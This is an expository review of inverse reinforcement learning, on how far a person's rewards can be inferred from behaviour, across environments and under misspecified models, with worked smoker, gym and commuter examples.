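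Armstrong develops this point in a second post, *Learning human preferences*. Simplicity is a good guide for inferring a mechanism from behaviour, but a poor one for deciding which parts of the mechanism to label beliefs, preferences or biases. Under the simplest labelling, almost everything may count as a preference, as with the rational smoker, or almost nothing may, as with the indifferent smoker.

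At Armstrong's talk, Daniel Filan objected that our idea of preference is richer than "anything in the head that affects a decision". For instance, people are more inclined to choose what they prefer. Armstrong agreed, and said that each such addition rules out many labellings but not nearly enough. The second post suggests adding that preferences should change more slowly than beliefs. That would help with a passing whim but not with the smoker's craving, which may be as stable as the wish to stop.

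A commenter on the second post is more hopeful that an algorithm would find preferences without being told to look for them. When hockey teams switch ends, each starts shooting at the opposite goal. Someone who thinks of each team as wanting to score can describe this change in a sentence, while someone with only a list of movements has to describe the play all over again. The same concept might be useful to an algorithm that needed short descriptions. Armstrong replied that people's theory of mind makes this concept easy for them, and that whether it would be easy for an algorithm is a question for experiments.

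Philosophers call a similar problem radical interpretation. In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott defends David Lewis's version, in which an interpreter must determine the beliefs and desires of an ordinary man called Karl. The interpreter has no direct access to Karl's mental life or to what his words mean, but can use facts about him beyond his observed choices. Theories of this kind also add constraints on what counts as a good interpretation. The best known is charity, the principle that the interpreter should interpret Karl as broadly reasonable. Charity is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, so these theories still need such an assumption even with far richer evidence.

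A scientific theory of how minds work may not provide the better prior over planners that one might hope for. Later attempts to learn the planner from data start from a similar hope. One approach treats biases as sensible ways for a brain with limited time and energy to pursue its goals in the environment where it evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this assumes people's goals are roughly those of evolution, which they are not. Christiano makes the same point about any principled answer to what the brain is optimising. The most likely answer is reproductive success, which isn't what a helper needs to know.

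Even with a complete theory, there might be several candidates for the reward. Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, notes that people value things in many ways and asks which of these an AI system should learn from. The smoker's brain may respond to nicotine as strongly as to anything else in the day, while the smoker sincerely judges that every cigarette is a mistake. A neuroscientist could measure both without learning which one the friend should act on.

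## Does watching the agent in several environments pin the reward down?

Suppose the smoker chooses by the softmax rule and has accurate beliefs about the risks of smoking, and the analyst knows this as well as the temperature and the discount factor. Cao and colleagues proved that a record from one environment still leaves one free number in the reward for every state. The natural remedy is to watch the same person under different conditions. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that this need not help when the planner is unknown, but here we assume it is known.

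### What one environment leaves open

Two rewards lead a soft planner to the same policy in a given environment exactly when they differ by a term of the form

w(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) w(s′)

where w assigns any number to each state. The name for adding such a term is potential shaping. The agent collects w(s) in its present state and pays γw(s′), on average, for the state it enters next. One step later it collects w(s′), which discounting makes worth γw(s′), so the two cancel. Over the whole future only the w of the starting state remains, and no choice can change that.

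The cancellation works only if the probabilities in the term match those in the environment. In the earlier example, each cigarette carries a one-in-ten chance of permanent illness, γ is 0.9 and λ is 1. The smoker takes 90% of opportunities to smoke while healthy and, we assume, half of them once ill. The table shows three rewards that reproduce this behaviour, and how often a healthy smoker with each reward would smoke at other levels of risk. Refraining while healthy has a reward of −2.30 in every row.

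| Attitude to illness | Value of illness relative to health | Reward for smoking while healthy | Share smoked, no risk | Share smoked, 10% risk | Share smoked, 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | −0.11 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Afraid | −20 | 1.69 | 98% | 90% | 82% |
| Welcoming | +30 | −2.81 | 38% | 90% | 96% |

The afraid smoker's reward for a cigarette is higher than the indifferent smoker's by 0.9 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.8, which offsets the expected penalty for illness when the risk is 10%. If the risk disappears, the extra 1.8 remains with nothing to offset, so the two smokers behave differently.

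In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a form of shaping that leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged in every environment. In their version, which Cao and colleagues compare with their own, the extra reward depends on the state the agent actually reaches. A reward that arrives only when the smoker falls ill would stop if the risk of illness disappeared. The problem arises when the reward for an action has the old environment's probabilities averaged into it. This also limits the theorems that follow, which assume that r(s, a) stays the same across environments. If a smoker's reward for a cigarette partly reflects the dread of a diagnosis, r(s, a) changes with the risk.

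### A second environment

Suppose two agents have the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities. Each policy gives an expression for the reward that contains an unknown value function. Setting the two expressions equal gives

λ ln π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ p₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′) = λ ln π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ p₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′)

for every state and action. That makes |S||A| linear equations in 2|S| unknowns. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if the equation

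w₁(s) − γ₁ Σ p₁(s′ | s, a) w₁(s′) = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σ p₂(s′ | s, a) w₂(s′)

can hold for every state and action only when w₁ or w₂ is the same number in every state. In other words, no shaping term except a constant goes unnoticed in both places. Their Theorem 2 says that for such a pair there are two possible outcomes. Either the two policies determine the reward up to a constant, or no reward is consistent with both.

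The smoker's case needs only two states, healthy and ill. Suppose a new filter removes the risk, and the smoker knows it. Smoking then no longer affects the future, so the log-odds of smoking equal the difference in reward between smoking and refraining. The formula for the first environment gives this difference as 2.20 − 0.09d, where d is the value of illness relative to health. If the smoker now smokes at 98.2% of opportunities, d must be −20, which means this is the smoker who fears illness.

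A difference in patience would also distinguish the two rewards. With a discount factor of 0.5 and the original risk, someone with the afraid smoker's reward would smoke at 97% of chances, and someone with the welcoming smoker's reward at 49%. But the analyst has to know both discount factors, which are hard to infer from a record of when people smoke.

The second outcome in the theorem makes the model testable. In a single environment, every policy has some reward that fits it. But the filter changes nothing for a smoker who is already ill, because the illness is permanent and cigarettes can't make it worse, so the model predicts that the smoker still lights up half the time. If an ill smoker lights up 80% of the time after the filter arrives, no reward fits the behaviour both before and after.

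Larger problems allow more checks on the model. With 10 states and 5 actions, a second policy supplies 40 independent numbers. We need only 9 of them to determine what the first policy left unknown, apart from the constant, so we can use the other 31 to test the model.

A contradiction shows that some assumption failed, but not which one. The smoker's tastes may have changed, the discount factor may be wrong, or the smoker may not be a soft planner. Even if every check passes, the reversed pair, an opposite reward with a negative temperature, remains possible because it fits equally well in every environment.

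### Other ways to fix the reward

Sometimes a single environment is enough, if the analyst can assume something more about the reward or the task.

A deadline may help pin the reward down. If a tenant stops weeding the garden in the last month of a lease, we learn how much of the earlier weeding was for later summers. Kim and colleagues used this idea in 2021 for tasks with a finite horizon, a reward that doesn't change over time and no random outcomes. Cao and colleagues extend it to random outcomes and to any final reward that the analyst knows, such as the return of a deposit. The agent must be able to reach every state at some common time, and its actions must vary enough in where they lead. When outcomes are certain, it is enough that the agent can stay in its starting state and that the horizon is at least one step longer than the trip to the farthest state. The approach fails if the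 reward itself changes over time, for example if the tenant enjoys gardening less in the last month.

Another possibility is to know the reward of one action, a₀, in every state. The values then have to satisfy

v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a₀) v(s′) = r(s, a₀) − λ ln π(a₀ | s)

This gives one equation for each unknown, and because γ is below 1, the equations always have exactly one solution. The values then determine every other reward, including the constant.

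If the reward assumed for a₀ is wrong, the error carries over into the estimated values and, through them, into the rewards for the other actions as potential shaping. An error that is the same in every state only adds a constant to the reward, but one that varies between states can make a forecast badly wrong.

The afraid smoker would smoke at 98% of opportunities with the filter. An analyst who sets the reward for refraining to zero in both states forecasts 97%. That assumption is nearly right, because this smoker's true reward for refraining differs by only 0.39 between health and illness. An analyst who instead sets the reward for smoking to zero in both states forecasts 87%. This second assumption implies that illness is slightly better for the smoker than health, so it wrongly predicts that making cigarettes safe would reduce smoking.

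A third possibility is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. When outcomes are certain, this assumption determines the reward up to a constant if and only if a chain of links connects all the states. Two states are linked when the agent can reach either from the same state by choosing different actions. For example, a person who is at the office every day and at home every night, whatever they choose, gives no evidence about which they prefer.

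The smoker example shows why this assumption is dangerous. If cigarettes themselves can't be rewarding, the only explanation for the smoker taking 90% of chances to light up is that they want to be ill. The equations have a unique solution, in which illness is worth 24.4 more than health.

### How different the environments have to be

In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned Cao and colleagues' condition into one that a computer can check. The coefficients of v₁ and v₂ in the equations above form a matrix, whose rank is the number of independent columns. The two environments determine the reward up to a constant if and only if this rank is 2|S| − 1. In 100 trials with randomly generated environments of 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, as required. On a grid of 100 squares,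 changing how often the agent's moves went astray was enough to determine the reward up to a constant, and so was changing only the discount factor.

These results assume that the analyst knows the policies exactly, and a small error in the policies can greatly change the estimated reward. Suppose the risk from a cigarette is one in a thousand instead of one in ten. The rank condition still holds, but the log-odds with the filter are now 2.20 − 0.0009d. If the smoker's true share with the filter is 90% and the analyst estimates 91%, the estimated value of illness changes from 0 to −129.

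Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) give a worse case, with two states, in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The expert wants to be in state 1. Its actions have no effect on where it goes in the first environment and almost none in the second, so it chooses nearly at random in both. The rank condition holds, yet the exact opposite of the expert's reward fits both policies almost perfectly. In a third environment, where actions matter, an agent trained on that opposite reward performs badly when measured by the expert's reward.

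They replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle. Each environment has its own set of shaping terms that leave behaviour unchanged, and principal angles measure how far apart two such sets point. The smallest angle is always zero, because adding a constant is harmless everywhere, so the second smallest, θ, is the one that matters. If the two experts come within ε̂ of the best possible performance under the fitted reward, then planning with that reward in any other environment loses at most

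ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ/2))

where η and σ depend on the problem. When θ is small, halving it roughly quadruples the bound.

In practice this guarantee is weak. With γ = 0.9, a temperature of 1 and rewards no larger than 1, the bound for maximum-entropy IRL includes a factor of e²⁰, about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants are large and describe the worst case. Their simulations are more encouraging. Two experts crossed a grid, one in a north wind and the other in an east wind. When the winds were stronger, the two environments differed more and the fitted reward worked better in a south wind, which neither expert had faced.

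A single environment gives no such guarantee, however much data the analyst has. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an earlier paper by the same pair, proves that an unrestricted reward fitted in one environment need not transfer exactly, even to environments very close to it. Exact transfer to all such nearby environments requires the reward to be correct up to a constant. The 2024 paper adds that approximate transfer to similar environments is still possible.

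### Tests of transfer

The damaged four-legged robot that learned to crawl was an early success for transfer, and it relied on one of these restrictions. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Fu, Luo and Levine made the reward depend only on the state. They also trained agents to reach a goal in a maze and then moved the opening. Only their method with a state-only reward consistently produced agents that found the new way through. Rewards that could also depend on the action encouraged the agent to follow the old path, which was now blocked.

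*f-IRL* (2020) reports running adversarial IRL on the same robot, using Fu, Luo and Levine's environment code, without matching the published performance. The paper's own method also produced a crawl, however.

If transfer depends on which environments are used, the analyst may do better by choosing them. Amin and Singh studied an experimenter who can place an optimal agent in environments with any transition probabilities. They showed that, for rewards that depend only on the state, a small, logarithmic number of experiments determines the reward up to its scale and a constant.

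Real experimenters have a limited set of environments and must spend resources on every demonstration. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) consider a learner that can request demonstrations in any of a fixed set of environments. It first goes through the set in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. After that, it always picks the environment expected to give the most information about the most uncertain parts of the reward. Villin and colleagues prove that after n rounds, the loss in any environment in the set is of order 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors. This rate doesn't depend on the number of environments. Outside the set, some error can remain however many demonstrations the learner gets, because none of the available environments reveals the relevant part of the reward.

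The experiments used sets of 100 small mazes with three possible goals. A version of the method that skipped the first phase did as well after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did after 100. This version often chose unsolvable mazes. An expert who can't reach any goal wanders at random, so the learner can infer that the squares within reach are all worth the same.

One of their comparisons gave each method 100 demonstrations in randomly generated environments and measured its worst loss over 1,000 new ones. When the available environments differed from one another unevenly, a reward fitted in only one environment lost 0.24, while copying the expert's policy from one environment lost 0.20. Fitting a reward to demonstrations from each environment in turn also lost 0.20, and the active method without the first phase lost 0.13. Ng and Russell's argument that a reward transfers better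 than a policy therefore fails here unless the demonstrations come from more than one environment. The comparison measured only the worst case, so a fitted reward might still do better on average. The simulated experts also followed the softmax rule exactly, with a temperature that the learner knew.

### Forecasts that don't need the exact reward

An analyst may not need to know which smoker this is to predict the effect of a tax. Suppose a tax lowers the reward for each cigarette by 1. While healthy, the afraid, indifferent and welcoming smokers all cut down from smoking at 90% of chances to 81%. Their rewards differ only by potential shaping, and the tax lowers each reward for smoking by the same amount without changing the probabilities of where each action leads, so the differences still cancel. The payment to the gym member in the earlier example is the same kind of change, but a filter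 is not, because it changes where an action leads.

Economists treat as a separate question what dynamic discrete choice models can establish about counterfactuals, meaning behaviour under conditions that have not occurred. *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games* (2024) places Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) among several papers on this question. A forecast of such behaviour is secure if every reward consistent with the data implies the same forecast.

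Rolland and colleagues prove a condition of this type for new environments. A reward fitted to two experts is guaranteed to work in a third environment if and only if watching an expert there would reveal nothing more about the reward. This is useful because exact identification is sometimes impossible. If part of the state, such as the weather, changes regardless of what the agent does, we can't determine the reward up to a constant, however many experts we watch. A commuter may love sunny days, but no choice of road brings more of them, so we can't learn this preference from the commute. We also don't need to know it to predict the commuter's route through another town.

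In one of their simulations, observing four experts cross a grid under different wind patterns was enough to predict good behaviour under any other pattern, although the reward remained ambiguous. Another simulation used a standard model of a firm that invests while its productivity varies randomly. Observing two firms with different amounts of randomness left the reward undetermined but allowed correct predictions for a third firm with far more. When the team assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features (sales, remaining capital and investment), the data determined the weights exactly.

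Knowing an agent's reward completely may not be enough to predict its behaviour if its beliefs are unknown. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that has learned exactly how well each of two treatments works on its patients, and must now choose one for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a set level. Two different models of how blood pressure affects the disease fit everything the AI has seen, but they imply different best treatments. An observer can conclude only that the AI's estimate of the first treatment's advantage in success rate lies between −0.4 and 0.8.

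Bellot and colleagues also prove exactly when an observer can rule out at least one of the choices. This is easier if the new condition was already common among the patients the AI was observed treating. The same difficulty arises with the smoker. If they don't believe the filter works, they will carry on as before, and an analyst who assumes they do believe it will conclude that they don't care about getting ill.

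Sometimes a helper has to act while several rewards still fit the observed behaviour but call for different actions. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, compare three ways to choose what to do. The helper can pick any reward that fits, which often generalises badly. It can also plan for the worst case among the rewards that fit, but this may be too cautious and is hard to compute. They prefer to plan with the centroid, the average of the rewards that fit within some bounded set.

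The average depends on how the analyst weights the candidates. Lazzati and Metelli show that a common choice, giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1, makes some policies more likely than others before the expert has done anything. They propose weights that avoid this, but treating policies evenly is a convention for when the analyst knows nothing else. If the analyst considers it equally likely that illness is worth −20 or +20 to the smoker, the average is zero, which describes someone who doesn't care about illness.

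## What a systematic bias does to the estimate

The results about several environments assume that the demonstrator follows the softmax rule. People also make errors that the rule leaves out, and some of these go in the same direction every time. The woman with the gym membership, for example, skips most Tuesdays and doesn't make up for it by training harder on the others. A longer record helps with many statistical problems, but it doesn't remove this bias, because errors in the same direction don't average out.

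### Where the estimate settles

When a model is wrong, maximum likelihood still leads somewhere definite. Write g for the true distribution of a person's choices and f_θ for the distribution that the model predicts with weights θ. As the record grows, the average log-likelihood of a choice approaches

E[ln f_θ] = E[ln g] − D(g ‖ f_θ)

Both averages are over the person's real choices, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between those choices and the model's predictions. The first term on the right doesn't depend on θ, so the weights with the highest likelihood are the ones with the smallest divergence. The estimate therefore converges on the weights whose predictions are closest to the observed behaviour.

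Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) derive the result in this way and refer readers to the econometrician Halbert White for the exact conditions. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982), White showed that the estimator converges to a well-defined limit, which may or may not give the right value for the parameter a researcher wants. The lecture notes assume independent observations, but one choice often affects the next. White's later book also covers dependent data. The statistician Cosma Shalizi explains in a review that the aim in that setting is only to converge to the best approximation to the truth, and that some kinds of misspecification prevent even that.

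A wrong model can still get some quantities right. If a researcher fits an exponential distribution to waiting times, the fitted mean equals the observed mean, whatever the real distribution looks like. Similarly, maximum-entropy IRL matches the observed feature counts even if its model of the demonstrator is wrong. But the weights measure what the demonstrator wants only if the demonstrator chooses by the softmax rule.

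If the woman goes to the gym on 27% of evenings, the fitted reward for a visit is −1, with a standard error of 0.23 after 100 evenings and 0.02 after 10,000. Chance events, such as a late meeting that keeps her away or a free afternoon that brings her in, average out over a long record. But if a craving for the sofa accounts for most of her absences, the estimate includes its full effect, and a longer record only makes the analyst more certain of the −1. Statisticians can use the sandwich estimator to correct the standard error when the model may be wrong, but this does not change the value that the estimate approaches as the record grows.

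### The gym membership in numbers

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives a version of the gym example small enough to work through in full. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits afterwards 30, and going home 0. The woman discounts hyperbolically, which many experiments suggest is closer to how people behave than discounting by a constant factor. A reward t steps away gets a weight of 1/(1 + t), so the first three weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

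On the day she joins, the full plan is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1

On the evening itself, exercising is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1

Only the date has changed. Exponential discounting is the only form of discounting under which the passing of time never reverses a preference between two plans.

Skalse and Abate distinguish three ways to handle such reversals. A resolute person keeps to the original plan, so she joins and exercises. A naive person makes a new plan at every step and expects to follow it, so she joins and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees that she would go home, so she doesn't join. In our example, the woman is naive, and we add softmax noise with λ = 1. She joins with probability e/(1 + e) = 0.73 and, once she is a member, exercises with probability 0.27.

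An analyst fits maximum-entropy IRL with γ = 1 and the reward for going home fixed at 0. The benefit always follows the exercise, so the record can determine only the sum of their rewards. That sum is −1 because the log-odds of exercising are −1. Being a member therefore has a soft value of ln(1 + e^−1) = 0.31. The log-odds of joining are +1, so the reward for joining must be 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. The fitted rewards, −1 for a visit (exercise plus benefit) and 0.69 for joining, reproduce her behaviour exactly, but the true rewards are +14 and −1.

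In the estimate, her bias appears as a dislike of going to the gym and an enjoyment of paying for it. A misspecification test that compares predicted with observed frequencies would not detect this error, because the frequencies match exactly.

We measure the damage by the undiscounted total of her true rewards, which gives a benefit next month the same weight as an effort tonight. This standard is a choice, although it is probably close to the one she would give if asked when she was calm and had time to think.

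| Behaviour | True reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Join and exercise | 13 | −0.31 |
| What she does now | 2.0 | 0.31 |
| Don't join | 0 | 0 |
| Join and go home | −1 | 0.69 |

The fitted reward ranks the three fixed plans in exactly the reverse of the true order. An assistant that maximised it would sign her up every time and send her home every time, for a score of −1. An assistant that copied her, bias included, would score 2.0. Optimising the estimate is worse than imitating the person, and here it is worse than having no assistant at all. (Tossing a coin at both decisions would score 3.)

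Copying her behaviour is still better than following the assistant's plan if we replace the undiscounted total with her own discounting on the day she joins. The full plan is then worth 1, her actual behaviour −0.34 and the assistant's plan −1. Going home is the better choice only from the point of view of the evening, when the fee has already been paid. Which of these views should count is a separate question.

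A sophisticated woman with the same rewards, who differs only in knowing herself better, would produce a different estimate. Because she knows she would probably go home, she joins only 27% of the time, and she exercises at the same rate as the first woman. The fit still assigns −1 to a visit, but it now assigns −1.31 to joining. An assistant that maximised this second estimate would never sign anyone up and would score 0, compared with the sophisticated woman's own average of 0.7.

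### A gym that holds her to it

Suppose another gym charges the same fee, but joining commits the member to exercise. The naive woman expects to exercise at either gym, so she still values joining at +1 and joins 73% of the time. Under the fitted reward, joining and exercising is worth 0.69 − 1 = −0.31, which implies that she will join only 42% of the time, so the analyst can see from the mismatch that something is wrong.

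No other reward would fit both gyms exactly either. Each option a soft planner has adds some value, because a log-sum-exp is larger than any of its terms. The planner would therefore more often join a gym that lets it go home than one that doesn't, but the woman joins both equally often. This is the second outcome in Cao and colleagues' theorem, in which no reward is consistent with both policies.

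If the analyst still fits a single reward to the pooled data, with equal numbers of joining decisions from the two gyms and unlimited data, the estimate closest to the observed behaviour is +1.14 for joining and −0.60 for a visit.

| Choice | Observed | Pooled fit |
|---|---|---|
| Joins the ordinary gym | 73% | 83% |
| Exercises once a member there | 27% | 36% |
| Joins the gym with the commitment | 73% | 63% |

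The total numbers of joins and visits are correct, as the feature-matching condition requires, but all three percentages and the signs of both rewards are wrong.

With the commitment, the woman's average true reward rises from 2.0 to 9.5. But an adviser who relied on the first fit would warn her against that gym, because that fit gives joining and exercising a negative reward.

The analyst can tell from the misfit that the model is wrong, but not which of the woman's choices shows what she wants. A second woman would produce the same three percentages at the two gyms if joining and visiting were each truly worth −1 to her, but she imagined on the day she joined that a visit would be worth +2. This second woman would be mistaken to join at all, and the gym with the commitment would harm her most.

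### When the analyst knows how she discounts

Even if the analyst is given the correct discount curve, the agent's behaviour leaves the reward too ambiguous. Skalse and Abate prove that, whatever the true reward is, some other reward produces the same behaviour but has a different optimal policy under exponential discounting with factor γ. Their theorem covers resolute, naive and sophisticated agents with softmax noise, in almost any task that is certain to end within a fixed number of steps. It assumes that the analyst has unlimited data and knows the agent's type, temperature and discount function. The only exception is when γ equals the weight the agent gives to the next step relative to the present one, which is 1/2 for the woman. A companion theorem shows that the same problem arises in that case too, in at least some environments.

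At the ordinary gym, the analyst who knows her discounting has two equations. Write j for joining, e for exercising and b for the benefit:

e + b/2 = −1

j + max(e/2 + b/3, 0) = 1

The true rewards, −1, −16 and 30, satisfy them. So do 1, −1 and 0, which describe someone who likes joining gyms but gets no benefit from exercise. Without discounting, the best plan is to exercise under the first set and to join without exercising under the second.

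If the analyst also knows that joining costs her 1, the equations have only one solution, the true one. The analyst can't infer this cost from her choices alone, and attempts to fit a bias explicitly depend on information of this kind.

### Errors that leave the ranking intact

Hyperbolic discounting is only one way the softmax rule can be wrong. In their longer study of misspecification, Skalse and Abate ask more generally which errors in the behavioural model are harmless. Their strictest test is whether the fitted reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward.

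Under the maximum-entropy model, the order is certain to be right in only one case, when the demonstrator is a soft planner whose temperature differs from the one the analyst assumed. This is because a wrong temperature only changes the unit of reward.

The assumed temperature can be wrong by any factor without distorting the estimated trade-offs, as long as the factor is the same in every state. Even purely random slips can distort them if the slips are more frequent in some states than in others. Suppose a minute is worth 0.4 to a commuter at any time of day, and one road is always five minutes slower. In the morning, the temperature λ is 1 and the commuter takes the faster road 88% of the time. In the evening the commuter is tired, λ is 4, and the share falls to 62%. An analyst who assumes λ = 1 throughout and allows separate weights for morning and evening will conclude that an evening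 minute is worth only 0.1. By that estimate, a new timetable that saves one minute in the morning and adds three in the evening is an improvement, although it leaves the commuter worse off.

A weaker test is whether the inferred reward gives the right optimal policy. Ramachandran and Amir's rule, in which the demonstrator plans as if every later choice will be perfect, does fairly well on this test. Skalse and Abate prove that it yields the right optimal policy whenever the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best action more often than any other, whatever the exact probabilities. The tired commuter meets this condition, but the woman at the gym doesn't, because she takes the best action on the evening, by the undiscounted standard, only 27% of the time.

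Maximum-entropy IRL doesn't have the same guarantee, because a soft planner can choose a worse action more often than a better one. On the map with three paths, even if path 3 is better than the others by 0.1, a soft planner takes the shared stretch 64% of the time, because it leads to two ways of finishing. Skalse and Abate found no simple description of the errors that maximum-entropy IRL tolerates under this weaker test. A model that assumes the demonstrator always chooses optimally tolerates no errors under either test.

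These theorems can mislead because they are so strict. A model fails the test if the order comes out wrong for even one reward, even if the only mistake is swapping two nearly equal routes.

### Small errors and large stakes

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) separate small errors from large ones by measuring how far the fitted reward is from the true one. Their measure removes the parts of each reward that never affect the order of policies, such as potential shaping, scales what remains to length 1, and takes half the distance between the results. It is 0 when the two rewards order all policies alike and 1 when they order them in reverse. The ordinary distance between two lists of numbers doesn't track this order. Doubling every reward produces a large distance but leaves the order unchanged, while rewards of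 0.01 and −0.01 for the motorway are close together but lead to opposite choices of road.

By this measure, the standard models are fragile. If the analyst has the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities, however small the mistake, no guarantee better than a distance of 0.5 is possible. At that distance, the two standardised rewards point 60 degrees apart. The result holds for maximum entropy, Ramachandran and Amir's rule, and optimal choice. For the discount factor, it requires only that actions have some effect on what happens next.

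The smoker example shows how a small mistake can have a large effect. As before, γ is 0.9, λ is 1, each cigarette carries a 10% risk of permanent illness, and the smoker smokes at 90% of opportunities while healthy. Suppose the smoker believes the risk is 9%, but the analyst assumes the smoker knows the true figure. Whatever value the analyst gives to illness, the fitted reward makes smoking at 90% of opportunities exactly right.

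The size of this error depends on how much worse illness is than health to the smoker, and two smokers who differ in this can leave the same record. If illness is worth 20 less than health, correcting the smoker's belief would lower the share from 90% to 89%. If illness is worth 1,000 less, correcting it would lower the share to under 1%. In the second case, a cigarette must be worth about 83 more than refraining, or the smoker would never accept the risk. The cigarette's value and the expected loss from illness are both large and nearly cancel, and one percentage point of risk changes the difference between them by 9.

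The theorem allows rewards of any size, so it includes cases even more extreme than this one. If an analyst has good reason to think the stakes are moderate, as they are for most commutes, a slightly wrong discount factor is less of a risk than the theorem suggests. The risk is greatest when someone accepts a small chance of disaster for a large immediate benefit, because a small error in judging that chance can determine whether the choice serves their aims.

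Another of their theorems concerns small changes to the observed policy, whatever their cause. For any behavioural model in which choices vary smoothly with rewards, arbitrarily similar policies can come from opposite rewards. This may matter little in practice. A driver who takes the motorway on 51% of trips and one who takes it on 49% have fitted rewards of +0.04 and −0.04. These are exact opposites by the scaled measure, but neither driver has much of a preference. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof establishes the problem only for rewards very close to zero, and that one could reasonably exclude these.

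An analyst can also be wrong about which options a person had. Skalse and Abate cite Freedman and colleagues, who found that this kind of error can be catastrophic in some cases. Even a simple error can reverse the sign of a fitted reward. Suppose a woman goes to the gym on 27% of evenings, but the gym is closed half the time. She goes on 54% of the evenings when it is open, so a visit should have a fitted reward of +0.15. An analyst who doesn't know about the closures would give it a reward of −1.

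### When a better model gives a better reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give a more hopeful account in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They ask whether the inferred reward steadily improves as the model of a person's behaviour improves. If so, an imperfect model can still be useful.

Their first theorem concerns tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, they can construct a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose true reward parameters are far from the estimate. The squared error is more than half the largest possible.

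In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether high or low numbers have more reward. The analyst sees one choice, 1, and infers that θ is close to 1. But when θ is almost 0, and only then, this person greatly overrates a tiny interval around 1. The true θ is near 0, so the inference is wrong, even though the interval can be so narrow that the bias hardly changes the overall distribution of choices.

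Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, since the bias would have to affect exactly the actions that the analyst happened to record. That seems right, because ordinary biases such as impatience don't depend on which actions an analyst records.

Their second theorem excludes these constructions by assuming that the log-probability of every action curves downwards, by at least some amount c, as the reward parameters vary. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone choose vanilla less often, raising it further can't make them choose vanilla more often. Under this assumption,

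average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between person and model

so halving the error in the model halves the bound on the error in the reward.

The assumption can fail even in ordinary cases. Hong and colleagues describe a nine-square grid where going up is the best move when the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Skalse and Abate object that the condition is opaque, that the theorem requires a single best-fitting reward when there are usually many, and that it relies on the ordinary distance between parameters.

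The gym example is consistent with the theorem and shows why an analyst may be unable to use the theorem. The divergence on the right-hand side is between the woman's behaviour and what the model predicts from her true reward. A soft planner for whom a visit was worth 14 would skip about one evening in 1.2 million. The woman skips 73%, so the divergence is large, about 9.7, and the theorem allows a large error in the reward. But the analyst doesn't know the true reward and can only compare the woman's behaviour with predictions from the fitted reward, which gives a divergence of zero.

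The constant can also make the bound very loose. Softmax probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1, so if rewards as large as 14 are possible, c is tiny and 2/c is about 2.4 million.

For two particular biases, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by the size of the bias. One is a false belief about how the world works, and the other is myopia, which they represent as a discount factor that is too low. The second bound is

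2|A|R / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ*)) × |γ − γ*|

where |A| is the number of actions, R the largest reward, γ the assumed discount factor and γ* the person's own. In a grid like the ones in their experiments, with five actions and a reward of 3 at the goal, a person who uses 0.97 where the analyst assumes 0.98 gives a bound of 500. The unknown reward in those experiments lies between 1 and 4, so no squared error can exceed 9. The formula shows that the error must vanish as the two discount factors converge, but it says little about how large the error is before then.

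Villin and colleagues report a similar guarantee for their method of choosing environments. If the expert isn't a soft planner with the assumed temperature, their transfer results still hold, with an added error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the best behaviour. That error would be small for a skilled driver, but the woman at the gym falls short of her best plan by 11 out of 13, so the guarantee would give her little protection.

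The experiments by Hong and colleagues are more encouraging than their bounds. In three small grids, a simulated demonstrator chose between a distant goal worth 3, with lava on the way, and a nearby stopping point worth 1. Moves went astray 30% of the time. Some demonstrators underestimated that figure and headed for the goal too often, while others were short-sighted and chose the stopping point too often. As the bias grew, so did the divergence between demonstrator and model, but the error in the inferred value of the goal grew less than proportionally to that divergence. The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad, both for demonstrators who misjudged their engines and for those still learning to play.

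They then collected games from ten people, who tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways to reach the pad. The team trained a policy to imitate these players and used it to improve the assumed model in stages, from a nearly perfect player to the imitation of real ones. The analyst could infer the pad's location more accurately as the model came closer to the real players.

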